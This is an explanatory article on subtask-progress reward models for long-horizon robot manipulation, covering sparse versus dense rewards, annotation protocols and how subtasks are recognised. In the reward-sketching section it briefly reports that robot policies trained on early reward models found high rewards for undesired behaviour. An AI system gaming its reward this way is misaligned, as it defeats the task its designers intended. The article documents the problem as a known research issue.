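# Subtask progress as a reward signal for long-horizon robot tasks

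## What is a subtask-progress reward, and what problem does it address?

A subtask-progress reward is a training signal that scores how far a robot has come through the ordered parts of a task, whereas a simpler signal scores only whether the whole task succeeded. Most of the work concerns robotic manipulation (grasping, moving and assembling objects), especially long-horizon tasks that require many correct actions, such as folding a T-shirt or putting together a model aeroplane. The score usually comes from a neural network that estimates progress from camera images. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that the field has grown rapidly in recent years but still lacks a shared framework.

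### Policies, rewards and returns

A robot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses its actions from what it observes. The state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position of each object, and how far a drawer is open. A real robot rarely has access to the full state, so it has to infer the rest from observations such as camera images and joint readings.

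An attempt at a task runs in steps. At each step the policy picks an action, the state changes, and a reward function assigns a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. Most methods multiply each future reward by a discount factor γ, at most 1, once for every step that it lies in the future:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so finishing sooner gives a higher return. In a long task with the same discount factor, a reward of 1 that arrives after 500 steps counts for less than 0.01.

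Behaviour cloning trains a policy without a reward. A human operator or another expert records demonstrations, and training adjusts the network until its actions match the recorded ones as closely as possible, on average over all recorded steps. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) point out that cloned policies struggle in situations the demonstrations do not cover, and that cloning does not take the task itself into account.

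Reinforcement learning learns from the robot's own attempts, or rollouts, by making actions that led to a higher return more likely. It can surpass the demonstrator, but someone has to supply the reward. In a simulator, a short program can compute the reward from the position of every object. A real robot with two or three cameras has no direct readout of those positions, so researchers train reward models to score what the robot has done. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, review several ways to build them: inferring a reward that would explain the demonstrations, fitting one to human rankings, measuring how close the current image is to an image of the goal, or using a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text. They find distance to the goal adequate for tasks with a single objective, but it fails to capture intermediate progress in tasks with several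 parts.

### One reward at the end, or credit along the way

Storing an object in a drawer takes three subtasks: opening the drawer, placing the object, and closing the drawer. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao et al., 2026) uses this example because each subtask depends on the one before.

A sparse reward for the task is 1 if the object ends up inside the closed drawer and 0 otherwise. Such rewards are easy to define. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar task, in which an arm must open a box and put a block inside, and a force sensor in the box is enough to detect success. But sparse rewards are hard to learn from. A robot that opens the drawer and then drops the object just short of it receives 0, the same as a robot that waves its arm in the air, so training can't favor the first attempt. Even a successful attempt yields only one number for hundreds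 of actions, which doesn't distinguish the useful ones from the rest. Giving one third for each completed subtask scores the first failed attempt above the second, and the robot receives the credit soon after the actions that earned it.

Suppose an untrained policy completes any given subtask by chance one time in ten, independently of the others. If it is rewarded only for finishing the whole task, it would earn a reward on average once in 1,000 tries for a task with three subtasks (0.1³), and once in a billion for a task with nine (0.1⁹). *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model developed at NVIDIA on a model-aeroplane assembly with nine subtasks. Each execution takes three to five minutes, and even at three minutes each, a billion attempts would take about 5,700 years. If the policy is rewarded for each subtask instead, it earns credit for the first about once in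 ten tries, however long the task is. Learning the first subtask also gives it more chances to attempt the next. Once it opens the drawer nine times in ten, in about 9% of its attempts it also earns credit for placing the object.

Many real robots can't make the 1,000 attempts needed, on average, to complete even a three-subtask task once. Chen, Cao and colleagues allowed theirs 120 training attempts per task. At one success in 1,000, a robot starting from scratch would have about an 11% chance of earning the sparse reward at least once in 120 attempts, though it would complete the first subtask about 12 times.

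Treating the subtasks as independent is a simplification. A robot cannot place an object in a closed drawer, and a clumsy grasp makes the placement harder. The multiplication is still valid if "one in ten" means the chance of completing a subtask once all the earlier ones have succeeded, but those chances differ between subtasks and change as the policy learns. *E3-TIR* (2026), a paper on language models that call software tools, gives the same calculation with independence as a stated assumption. With a 50% chance of success at each of ten steps, all ten succeed in just under one of every 1,000 tries. One in ten is also optimistic for a policy that has just begun training. Nair and colleagues put the chance of grasping an object through random actions close to zero, so the policy may never earn credit for even the first subtask. This is one reason to estimate local progress, the share of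 the current subtask already done, in addition to counting completed subtasks.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied how many lucky successes a learner needs, using small language models trained on a puzzle. When the right action was rare, a training run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups of attempts in which that action won predicted which runs would learn it, and runs where this number was about 35 had an even chance. That threshold is specific to the puzzle and can't be carried over precisely to robot arms, but the result supports the calculation's premise that learning depends on how often success turns up by chance.

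Robot experiments give similar results. Nair and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with demonstrations to train a simulated arm to stack blocks. With four blocks and a sparse reward, given only when all of them were in place, the policy succeeded 1% of the time. With credit for each block in place, the same method reached 91%. These are medians of only two training runs. The gap also shrank when some training attempts began from states partway through a demonstration, to 54% with the sparse reward and 73% with credit for each block. With three blocks, the policy reached 99% on the sparse reward alone, so demonstrations can make a sparse reward work until the task gets too long.

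Chen, Cao and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 18 long tasks from RLBench, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks. Every reinforcement learning run began from the same cloned policy, which succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on average. Average success was 6.8% after further training on a sparse reward, 22.6% after training on progress scores from an earlier reward model, ReWiND, and 31.8% with the full RoboLongR system. On the drawer task, the corresponding rates were 14.0% for the cloned policy, 12.7% for the sparse reward, 34.0% for ReWiND and 49.3% for RoboLongR.

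The drawer result suggests that the rarity of rewards is only part of the problem. A policy that succeeds one time in seven does receive the sparse reward, but 200,000 steps of training on it brought no improvement. This is consistent with the difficulty of working out which actions led to success. Frequent feedback isn't enough by itself either. Average success fell to 2.9% with rewards from LIV, a reward model that had no training specific to these tasks.

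Rewarding intermediate steps also has a drawback. Riedmiller and colleagues argue that a reward shaped by the experimenter inevitably biases the solutions a robot can find, while a sparse reward leaves it free to discover a better one. Unlike the drawer task, which allows little variation in order, table setting can be done in many orders, so a reward that required forks before plates would penalise good work.

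### Success, progress and reward

Success detection gives a yes-or-no result, such as whether the object is inside the closed drawer. Progress estimation gives a number for how much of the task is done. A designer must then choose how to compute the reward, which is the number used in training, from the progress estimate.

Cao and colleagues compute whole-task progress as (k + p)/K, where K is the number of subtasks, k the number already completed, and p the local progress in the current one. Six completed subtasks out of nine and half of the seventh give 6.5/9. If the robot then drops the screw that it was inserting, p returns to zero and the total falls to 6/9. The setback cancels the current attempt and leaves the credit for the first six subtasks alone. Applied to the drawer, the same rule gives figures like these:

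| Moment in the attempt | Success? | Whole-task progress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed, object on the table | No | 0 | |
| Drawer half open | No | 1/6 | +1/6 |
| Drawer fully open | No | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| Placement half done | No | 1/2 | +1/6 |
| Object slips back onto the table | No | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Object in the drawer | No | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| Drawer closed on the object | Yes | 1 | +1/3 |

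Cao and colleagues base the reward on the last column, so it is positive when the robot advances and negative when it slips back. Without discounting, these changes add up to final progress minus initial progress, so dropping and recovering the object adds nothing to the total. (Potential-based shaping is closely related, but multiplies the later value by γ before subtracting the earlier one.) Chen, Cao and colleagues instead use the progress score itself as the reward at every step. If a robot stops with the object in the drawer and the drawer still open, it receives no further reward under the first rule but about 2/3 at every step under the second. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can favour prolonging an unfinished attempt.

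Some models do not output a progress score. Zhang and colleagues describe models that estimate the change between two observations and models that only rank one state or attempt above another. The estimated changes must be added up to recover whole-task progress, and the rankings must be converted into numbers before training can use them.

They also warn against equating a reward's accuracy with its usefulness. A reward may improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, since exploration, the policy's design and the environment also affect the outcome. An accurate estimator may still be too noisy to learn from, or too slow to run at every control step. Low prediction error and policy improvement are therefore only weak evidence of each other.

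### Why one image is often not enough

Zhang and colleagues call progress a "latent and history-dependent task state", meaning that a single image may not reveal it. This is partly because progress depends on the task. An open drawer is the end of "open the drawer", a third of the way through storing an object, and the beginning of "close the drawer".

The current image also may not show what the robot has already done. A closed drawer looks much the same from outside whether or not it holds the object, so a robot that closes it empty can appear to have finished. Similarly, when a robot must pick up and place several objects, the second pick can look nearly identical to the first, even though the robot has already placed one object. *Reinforcement Learning* uses the term perceptual aliasing for images that match several situations, each of which may require a different action. The standard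 solution is to keep some record of past observations.

A model that scores one image at a time runs quickly and is easy to use while the robot is moving. A model that scores a sequence of images has better evidence but needs more computation, and if it uses later frames, it can only score an attempt afterwards. A short window of recent images helps little when the decisive event happened before the window began. Zhang and colleagues count reliable memory over long tasks among the field's unsolved problems.

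### Two uses of the signal

One use of a subtask-progress reward is to weight demonstrated actions. Ordinary behaviour cloning gives every recorded action equal weight, even when the operator misses the drawer handle and reaches again. Chen, Yu and colleagues compare estimated progress before and after each short run of actions and turn the difference into a weight between 0 and 1. They then train the policy to minimise the weighted average of its imitation errors. A clean pull on the handle gets a weight of 1, and a movement that loses progress gets 0. The robot does not need to act during this training, and the policy still learns only from the recorded actions.

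The other use is to reward the robot's own actions through reinforcement learning, either while it practises or afterwards from recordings (offline reinforcement learning). Cao and colleagues used one reward model for offline reinforcement learning on short tasks and for weighted cloning on long assembly tasks, where the recordings included the policy's own rollouts as well as human actions. In weighted cloning, an error in the progress estimate changes how much weight recorded actions receive, but when the robot practises for reward, the same error can draw the policy towards states that no demonstration contains.

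## Why can subtask progress be easier to specify than a reward for the whole task?

People must first supply the information that defines a progress score, whether the score is used to weight demonstrations or to reward a robot as it practises. The six main ways to do this require different amounts of skill and time, and each leaves some decisions to someone else.

| Method | What people supply | What stays open |
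|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula, and a sensor reading for every quantity in it | Whether the formula captures the task |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations | Which of many fitting rewards is the right one |
| Numerical scoring | A number for each chosen frame | Whether two annotators mean the same by 0.6 |
| Reward sketching | A curve drawn over the video | The scale, which varies between annotators |
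| Comparison | A choice of the better of two attempts | When each attempt gained or lost progress |
| Subtask marking | The start and end of each subtask | What happens inside a subtask, and what each one is worth |

### Writing a reward or inferring one

An engineer writing a dense reward for the drawer task might penalise the distance from gripper to handle, reward each centimetre the drawer opens, then penalise the distance from object to drawer. Each term needs a measurement and a weight, so the engineer must decide how much a centimetre of drawer travel counts compared with a centimetre of reaching. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) say in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* that hand-written rewards are acceptable for simple behaviours such as grasping but scale badly as tasks become more complex. Language models can now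 write the reward code, but Chen, Yu and colleagues point out that it often relies on simulator readings that a real robot lacks.

In inverse reinforcement learning, operators demonstrate the task instead of writing a reward, and an algorithm looks for a reward under which their behaviour would be optimal. Too many rewards meet that condition, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. Rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. And the demonstrations may not include any situation in which two candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour. If a lamp stands well to one side of the drawer and the operator never goes near it, a reward for storing the object fits the recordings as well as a reward for storing the object without touching the lamp. The two rewards would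 lead to different behaviour only if somebody moved the lamp in front of the drawer.

More recordings of the same kind don't help identify the reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They show that, for problems with entropy regularisation (a bonus for varied choices), an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. An operator can hardly change their discount factor on request, so in practice they would have to demonstrate the task in more settings.

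Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a unique reward is often unnecessary, because any candidate with the same optimal policies as the true reward will do. Ambiguity about the reward's scale is therefore harmless, but the ambiguity about the lamp is not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) raises the possibility that different kinds of data rule out different candidates. Subtask marks could be one such kind of data, since an annotator who marks when the object is in the drawer adds information about the task that the arm's movements alone don't contain.

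### Scores, curves and comparisons

The most direct way to label progress is to watch a recording and give each frame a number from 0 to 1. *ARM* (2026) describes this as mentally demanding and prone to inconsistency, because people disagree about what counts as progress. *HELP* (2026) uses a lighter version in which annotators edit a written plan of the task and assign signed progress values only at keyframes where something changes, including setbacks and recoveries.

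Reward sketching was an earlier attempt to make scoring fast. In the system that Cabi and colleagues built at DeepMind, an annotator moves through the video with the cursor and draws a curve of perceived progress, reserving a band at the top for frames in which the goal is achieved. They report that one person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower rate. One contractor took eight hours to draw 500 sketches containing about 20,000 reward values, or roughly 42 values a minute. The tasks and tools differed, so the two rates are only loosely comparable.

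Annotators in the 2019 work largely agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better, but often disagreed on the scale. One person might give a loosely gripped block 0.3 and another might give it 0.6. Cabi and colleagues therefore relied mainly on the order of the values. When a sketch placed one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same episode, training pushed the reward model to place it at least 0.1 above. A separate term trained the model to recognise which frames counted as successes. Cabi and colleagues note that sketching would be hard for tasks in which speed matters or the motion repeats, as in walking. Policies trained on early reward models also often found high rewards for undesired behaviour, so annotators sketched those episodes too and the team retrained the reward model, typically two or three times per task.

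An annotator can watch two attempts and pick the better one instead of scoring each, which Zhang and colleagues consider easier than giving a calibrated score. But two three-minute recordings at 30 frames a second contain 10,800 frames, and the choice gives only one bit of information about them. A reward based on changes in progress depends on when each gain and loss occurred. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event2Reward* that a verdict on the whole attempt doesn't determine this, because a failed attempt can retain partial progress and a successful one can include a dropped cup.

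Several recent schemes label the direction of progress instead. *ARM* has annotators label the change between two moments as progressing, stagnant or regressing, and *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) has them divide a recording into intervals of rising and falling progress. Nie and colleagues mark stalls, losses and recoveries, and tie each to a reference moment. If a cup falls, for example, later frames must score lower than the frame before the fall. These labels don't specify how large a loss is. Nie and colleagues take their scale from elapsed time in clean successful recordings, although time is a poor guide to progress when the pace varies.

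Annotators who mark subtasks don't need to score anything, because a fixed rule supplies the numbers. Chen, Yu and colleagues had annotators watch footage of T-shirt folding from a camera above the table and record the first and last frame of each listed subtask.

### A timed comparison

Cao and colleagues, who built the Grana reward model, compared four ways of annotating recordings: numerical scores, subtask boundaries, action-quality marks, and boundaries and quality marks together. Twelve annotators labelled 100 recordings, and two other reviewers jointly assessed each annotation. Annotators used quality marks to flag stretches where the robot acted clumsily, such as by holding a screw out of line with its hole, or lost progress, such as by dropping the screw.

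| What annotators supplied | Acceptance | Minutes per minute of video (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 0.76 | 2.6 ± 0.6 |
| Quality marks only | 0.90 | 1.4 ± 0.3 |
| Subtask boundaries only | 0.96 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Boundaries and quality marks | 0.90 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |

Annotating boundaries with quality marks took 42% less time than assigning numerical scores, and reviewers sent back 10% of the annotations instead of 24%. An accepted annotation is one that followed the written protocol without revision, so it can still produce the wrong reward if the protocol is bad. Marking boundaries alone was fastest and had the highest acceptance rate, partly because it requires the fewest decisions, but boundaries don't show when the robot drops a screw and picks it up again before finishing the subtask. Cao and colleagues say that boundaries can match the fuller labels on clean recordings,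 where nothing goes wrong. Adding quality marks to the other recordings takes an extra 0.4 minutes per minute of video.

The study also compares the team's own protocol with only one form of numerical scoring, and a more precise scoring guide might have narrowed the gap. *ACAP* (2026), which uses human labels to evaluate robot policies, gives an example of one. Annotators mark the frame in which a milestone is first reached, and a rubric sets the milestone's score in advance, for example 25% for each of four flowers released in a vase. Annotators can still add intermediate scores for the quality of the result.

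### Does the argument for subtasks hold?

The argument is that anyone can see subtask boundaries on video, so people agree on them. The same subtasks also recur in other tasks, so what a reward model learns about one carries over. When an estimate is wrong, an engineer can trace the error to a single subtask.

Many subtask boundaries are clear, such as whether a flower is in the vase, but a T-shirt has no single moment at which it becomes flat. Chen, Yu and colleagues list judging whether the shirt is flat enough as one of the difficulties their policy faces, and the annotator has to make the same judgement. The end of a well-defined action can also be hard to place. In *ENIGMA-360* (2026), a dataset of people doing industrial work, most disagreements about timing came from trailing movements, such as a hand slowly withdrawing after tightening a screw.

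How closely annotators agree on when an action starts and ends depends on their instructions. The usual measure is temporal overlap, the time both annotators marked divided by the time either marked. In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) gave annotators only the name of an action in first-person video and found a mean overlap of 0.63. For two ten-second segments, that is an offset of about 2.3 seconds. A different group, given explicit rules about the phases of an action, reached 0.83, an offset of about 0.9 seconds. Without such rules, the same label can cover very different spans. In one existing dataset, "cut pepper" covered a single three-second slice in one clip and 80 seconds in another, from picking up the knife to slicing the whole pepper.

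*ENIGMA-360* reports an overlap of 0.90 on a sample of 26 videos, compared with a typical 0.60 to 0.75 for general action datasets. *HD-EPIC* (2025), another first-person video dataset, assigned at least three annotators to each action and added more until enough of them agreed. So people agree on boundaries, but mostly after someone has written careful rules or had several people label each action.

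These figures all come from videos of people. For robots, Nie and colleagues compared labels from a VLM with independent human labels on 8,146 recordings. The labels matched on the main type of event in 87.56% of recordings, though Nie and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish agreement on the boundaries. Because of conflicts or missing information, 1,370 recordings (about 17%) went to a third reviewer. The comparison is between a VLM and a person, so it is only indirect evidence of how well two people would agree.

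Small disagreements about where a subtask ends matter less than disagreements about how much progress a given moment represents. Suppose a nine-part assembly includes two adjoining 20-second subtasks, with progress rising evenly through each. If two annotators place the boundary one second apart, their figures for whole-task progress never differ by more than about 0.006. Annotators who mark the same grip as 0.3 and 0.6 differ by fifty times as much. Models can still be sensitive to timing. Moltisanti and colleagues found that action-recognition software lost 2% to 10% of its accuracy when they shifted the start and end of clips, even though each shifted clip overlapped the original by at least half.

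The evidence that learning about subtasks transfers to new tasks is encouraging but mixed. Cao and colleagues trained their reward model on 200 mostly short tasks before adapting it to two long assemblies. The earlier training reduced its error by 16% to 28% for both assemblies and both sizes of adaptation set. SARM2, a rival model with a fixed vocabulary of actions, improved in only two of the same four comparisons, even with its vocabulary mapped to the new tasks by hand. Recurring subtasks therefore seem to help most when their descriptions can be reused unchanged in the new task, as the ordinary-language phrases in Cao and colleagues' model can. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of shared subtasks from the benefit of training on more robot video.

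In one test, estimating the current subtask separately from the progress within it made errors easier to trace. On a toy car assembly with ten subtasks, and with no training on that task, the Grana model picked the right subtask 69% of the time, and its progress estimates had a typical error of 1.38 subtasks. When Cao and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose the subtask, with 87% accuracy, and kept Grana's estimates of progress within it, the error fell to 0.49. Most of the original error therefore came from choosing the wrong subtask, so a developer would know to improve that step. GPT-6 Astra's direct estimate of whole-task progress had an error of 1.58, which can't be traced to a particular step in the same way.

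Tracing becomes harder when one subtask undoes another. Cao and colleagues assume that completed subtasks stay completed, so if the robot knocks off the aeroplane's wing while tightening a screw, the total still includes credit for the wing. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) revokes the credit for an earlier action when a later one destroys its effect. This requires labels that link each destructive action to the one it undid, which is more work than marking a boundary between subtasks.

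### What a list of subtasks leaves out

The most serious objection to rewarding subtask progress is that a list of subtasks specifies a procedure, whereas the user usually wants an outcome. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and define whole-task progress relative to a "user-specified procedure". Chen, Yu and colleagues discarded any recording of T-shirt folding that didn't contain their complete sequence of subtasks, so a shirt folded neatly in some other way contributed nothing to the reward model. Riedmiller and colleagues see this kind of bias in any reward shaped by the experimenter.

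Cao and colleagues reply in part that their list is text, so a user can supply a different valid order or a finer division. But the training labels still follow whichever list the designers chose. The objection is also weaker when the milestones are outcomes. In the *ACAP* rubric, releasing any flower in the vase counts, however the robot held it. The T-shirt list, in contrast, includes "grab near side and fold", which prescribes a movement.

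Someone must also decide how finely to divide the task and how much each part is worth, and the two choices interact. Chen, Yu and colleagues used a five-part list for one set of T-shirt recordings and an eight-part list for another. The longer list splits folding into five movements and merges two short opening steps. They gave each subtask credit in proportion to its average share of the time, while Cao and colleagues give every subtask an equal share. Applying both rules to both lists gives these shares for folding:

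| Rule for credit | Five-part list | Eight-part list |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share per subtask | 20% | 62.5% |
| Average share of the time | 55% | 54% |

With equal shares, writing the list differently triples the value of folding. Shares based on time barely change, but they reflect how long a subtask takes rather than how important it is. Taking the shirt from the pile gets 5%, although no other subtask can happen without it.

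Xu and colleagues call manual division into stages "subjective" and replace it with a rule that defines a subtask as a run of consecutive operations on the same object. Within each subtask, each type of action earns credit according to its typical duration. The rule makes the division more uniform but introduces other choices. For instance, a failed grasp earns half credit until a later event revokes it, and the video provides no basis for choosing a half over a third.

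A list of subtasks leaves out some qualities of good execution. A robot that knocks over the lamp on its way to the drawer still completes all three subtasks and receives full credit. Chen, Yu and colleagues had annotators mark serious mistakes, such as an arm hitting the table hard, but excluded those recordings from training, so the reward model had no labelled examples of such mistakes. The quality marks in Grana slow the progress curve during clumsy execution, but every successful subtask still ends at 1, so a rough insertion and a gentle one receive the same total. Comparing attempts captures this difference better, because a person watching two successful attempts can prefer the gentler one. An engineer could also add a penalty for excessive force to any of these rewards, but that means returning to a hand-written term with its own sensor and weight.

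### Work saved and work moved

The clearest advantage is that annotators need less time. At the rates in the Grana study, 100 four-minute recordings would take about 17 hours to score numerically and 10 hours to label with boundaries and quality marks. Adding the same labels to the 15 recordings that Cao and colleagues used to adapt their model to a new task would take about an hour and a half. Annotators also don't need to agree on a numerical scale, because two people who mark the same events get the same progress curve.

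The designers now set the numbers that annotators would otherwise choose. To turn marks into a progress curve, Cao and colleagues let progress rise 20 times as fast in normal execution as in clumsy execution. For screw insertion, one of nine subtasks, they also capped progress before a failure at 0.95 and set nine seconds as the shortest time in which an attempt could reach that cap. They based the cap and the minimum time on more than 20 trials, some with deliberately induced failures. Some errors cancel out when annotators score frames independently, but an error in the designers' rule appears in every label, so hiring more annotators won't remove it.

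Automation shifts human work from marking subtask boundaries to checking them. Xu and colleagues have a VLM propose the boundaries, while people check a sample of the training recordings and every recording in the test set. Nie and colleagues also start with machine labels, but still inspected all of their roughly 100,000 raw recordings by hand. Subtask marking saves the most work when a task already has an accepted procedure with visible milestones, such as assembling a model from instructions, and much less when the designers must first agree on what counts as finished, as with a flattened shirt.

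## How are the subtasks identified?

Subtasks are identified at two stages. Before training, a person or a program divides the recorded demonstrations into subtasks to give the reward model labels to learn from. When the robot later attempts the task, the reward model has to recognise which subtask the robot has reached. Whoever divides a recording can use all of it, for example by checking the next few seconds to see whether a grasp held, but a model that scores the robot while it moves has only the frames so far.

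The methods below start with those that need the most human labelling and end with those that need none.

### Boundaries marked by hand

For T-shirt folding, Chen, Yu and colleagues called their five-part list of subtasks the "sparse" protocol and their eight-part list the "dense" one. They applied the first to 500 recordings and the second to 200 others. (The names refer to the number of labels and have nothing to do with sparse rewards.)

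| Sparse protocol | Dense protocol |
|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | Grab the shirt and move it to the centre |
| Move it to the centre | (part of the step above) |
| Flatten it | Flatten it |
| Fold it | Fold the near side; fold the far side; rotate the shirt 90 degrees; fold the bottom; fold the "2/3 side" |
| Put it in the corner | Put it in the corner |

A classifier trained on the marked recordings recognises the current subtask. It takes the first frame of the attempt, eight recent frames taken one second apart, and the robot's joint readings, and outputs a probability for each subtask on the list. The most probable subtask goes to a second network, which estimates local progress. The two marking protocols share most of the network but have separate output layers, so recordings marked under either one can be used for training.

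Chen, Yu and colleagues tested each protocol by using the model's progress estimates to sort 36 rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures. A model trained only on the dense recordings classified 20 correctly, one trained only on the sparse recordings 32, and one trained on both 35. They attribute the dense-only model's lower score to the smaller and less varied set of dense recordings. Because the two sets differ in size and content, the comparison doesn't show whether eight labels are better than five.

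This method's typical errors come from what the protocol leaves out. Discarding recordings that lack a listed subtask keeps the labels consistent but removes examples of skipped steps. The classifier would never be trained on a recording in which the robot closes an empty drawer, for example, even though that case is the most important one to distinguish from success. A protocol can allow some variation. The list for unloading a dish rack was to grasp and lift a dish, hand it to the other arm if necessary, and place it on the table. But each new task still needs its own list, marked recordings and a retrained classifier.

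### Matching images to descriptions

Written descriptions can replace a dedicated classifier. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) defines a subtask as a distinct step involving a single target object and attaches a text instruction to each one. Its reward model, REDS, still learns from demonstrations with marked subtasks. Predefined code marks them in Meta-World, a suite of simulated tabletop tasks, while human annotators mark them in FurnitureBench, a furniture-assembly benchmark.

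During an attempt, REDS converts the images into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their content, and compares it with the embedding of each subtask's description. It selects the subtask with the closest description as the current one. Chen, Yu and colleagues object that this becomes unreliable when the descriptions are similar. The dense T-shirt protocol has this problem because folding the near side and folding the far side differ by one word and involve nearly the same movement. The drawer task has it too, because "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" mention the same object and an image taken halfway through could belong to either.

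The objection is plausible, but the published comparison supports it only weakly. On T-shirt demonstrations, the mean squared error of REDS's progress estimates was 0.036, compared with 0.009 for the model with a dedicated classifier. But REDS's reward rises in steps, which would increase its error even if it always chose the right subtask. The rollout results are harder to interpret because the overall score that Chen, Yu and colleagues report for REDS corresponds to about 21 correct classifications out of 36, while their counts by category add up to 27. A direct test would keep the recordings fixed and change only the wording of the descriptions.

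### A vocabulary shared across tasks

Folding a shirt and clearing a table have different subtasks, but both include picking something up and putting it down. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap to avoid writing and marking a new list of subtasks for every task. Its model recognises action primitives, short actions such as picking, placing, pressing or sweeping that recur across tasks.

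The vocabulary is based on 200 selected hours of annotated robot recordings covering 100 tasks. Actions that looked alike, such as pouring and dumping, were merged, as were opposites that rarely occur in the same task, such as pulling and pushing. This left 21 primitives, which account for more than 90% of the time in the recordings. The published list has only 19 entries, plus a "dummy" entry for actions outside the vocabulary.

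The training set contains three hours of examples for each primitive, drawn from as many tasks as possible, so that common actions such as picking don't dominate. Another three hours of rare actions and movements that reset the scene form a null class, which also serves as a fallback when the model is uncertain. In total, there are 22 classes and 66 hours of training data.

The classifier takes six frames, one second apart, from each of three cameras (one above the table and one on each wrist), together with the robot's joint readings. A pretrained image network, which stays fixed during training, converts each frame into an embedding. A small transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence, combines the embeddings and outputs a probability for each of the 22 classes. The classifier can run while the robot moves because it uses only past and present frames. The predicted primitive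 determines which part of a separate progress model handles the current moment.

Averaged over all time steps in ten test tasks, the classifier chose the right primitive 85% of the time. Accuracy varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Correct primitive |
|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt | 98% |
| Sweeping up paper scraps | 91% |
| Putting plates in a dish rack | 79% |
| Setting a dinner table | 71% |
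| Putting away an umbrella | 58% |

The T-shirt figure is less impressive than it looks because flattening and folding count as one primitive. Together they take up 80% of the time under the earlier sparse protocol. On recordings with similar proportions, a classifier that always output "fold/flatten" would be right about 80% of the time. Merging them also removes the boundary between flattening and folding, so the progress model itself has to detect when the shirt is flat enough to fold.

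The drawer task has a similar problem. If pushing and pulling share a class, the labels are pull, pick, place, pull, and opening the drawer gets the same label as closing it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues justify merging opposites by saying they rarely occur together, but storing an object in a drawer requires both. The primitive alone doesn't distinguish the two movements, but the progress model may still do so because it also receives the images and the name of the task.

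A primitive identifies what the arm is doing, not how far the robot has come through a list. When a robot clears five plates, picking up the first has the same label as picking up the fifth. Recognising primitives still seems to help. Chen, Zheng and colleagues compared two simpler versions of the model and found a mean squared error in progress of 0.034 without the classifier and 0.026 with it. The vocabulary comes from two-armed robots at a table, and the researchers say that a mobile robot or another type of body would need a new set of primitives and a retrained classifier.

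### Lists written in ordinary language

A fixed vocabulary also has no entry for an action that nobody anticipated. Grana (Cao et al.) avoids this by having the user list the subtasks in ordinary language. A VLM compares these descriptions with images from several cameras and selects the subtask that is still unfinished. The number of subtasks isn't built into the network, so a new list doesn't require replacing any part of the model. Training still requires recordings with marked subtask boundaries, and the penalty for a wrong choice grows with its distance from the correct subtask in the list.

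Selecting the unfinished subtask can give a different result from recognising the current action. Suppose the robot reaches for the drill while the screw is only halfway in. A classifier of primitives should label the movement as picking up an object, but Grana should still select screw insertion because the robot hasn't finished it. Reaching early for the next tool should therefore not count as progress.

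The model's usual error is selecting the wrong subtask. This caused most of the error in Grana's progress estimates for the unfamiliar toy car. The model can use later frames, and Cao and colleagues scored the recordings from their policy experiments after each attempt had ended.

A VLM can write the list of subtasks as well. In Robometer, another VLM-based reward model, a VLM proposes the subtasks, and the system moves to the next one when it predicts that the current one has succeeded, according to Cao and colleagues. The user only has to write the task itself, but the proposed list might omit a necessary step, and a false prediction of success would advance the robot too soon. In the drawer task, if the system wrongly predicted that placement had succeeded, it would reward the robot for closing an empty drawer.

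### Subtasks defined in code

In a simulator, a language model can write both the list of subtasks and the rule that recognises each one. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's GPT-4o a description of the task, the environment and the variables that the simulator records. In a single response, GPT-4o lists the subtasks in a "verb + noun" format and works out the condition that completes each one. It also writes a function that takes the simulator's current state and returns the number of the current subtask.

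For the drawer, such a function could be three lines long:

- If the object is inside the drawer, the current subtask is "close drawer".
- Otherwise, if the drawer is open, it is "place object".
- Otherwise, it is "open drawer".

The function runs at every step without calling the language model again, whereas some earlier systems called one at each step to update the plan or check for completion. Setbacks need no special treatment. If the object falls out, the first condition fails and the function goes back to "place object". The function handles a closed empty drawer correctly because the simulator records where the object is even when no camera could see it.

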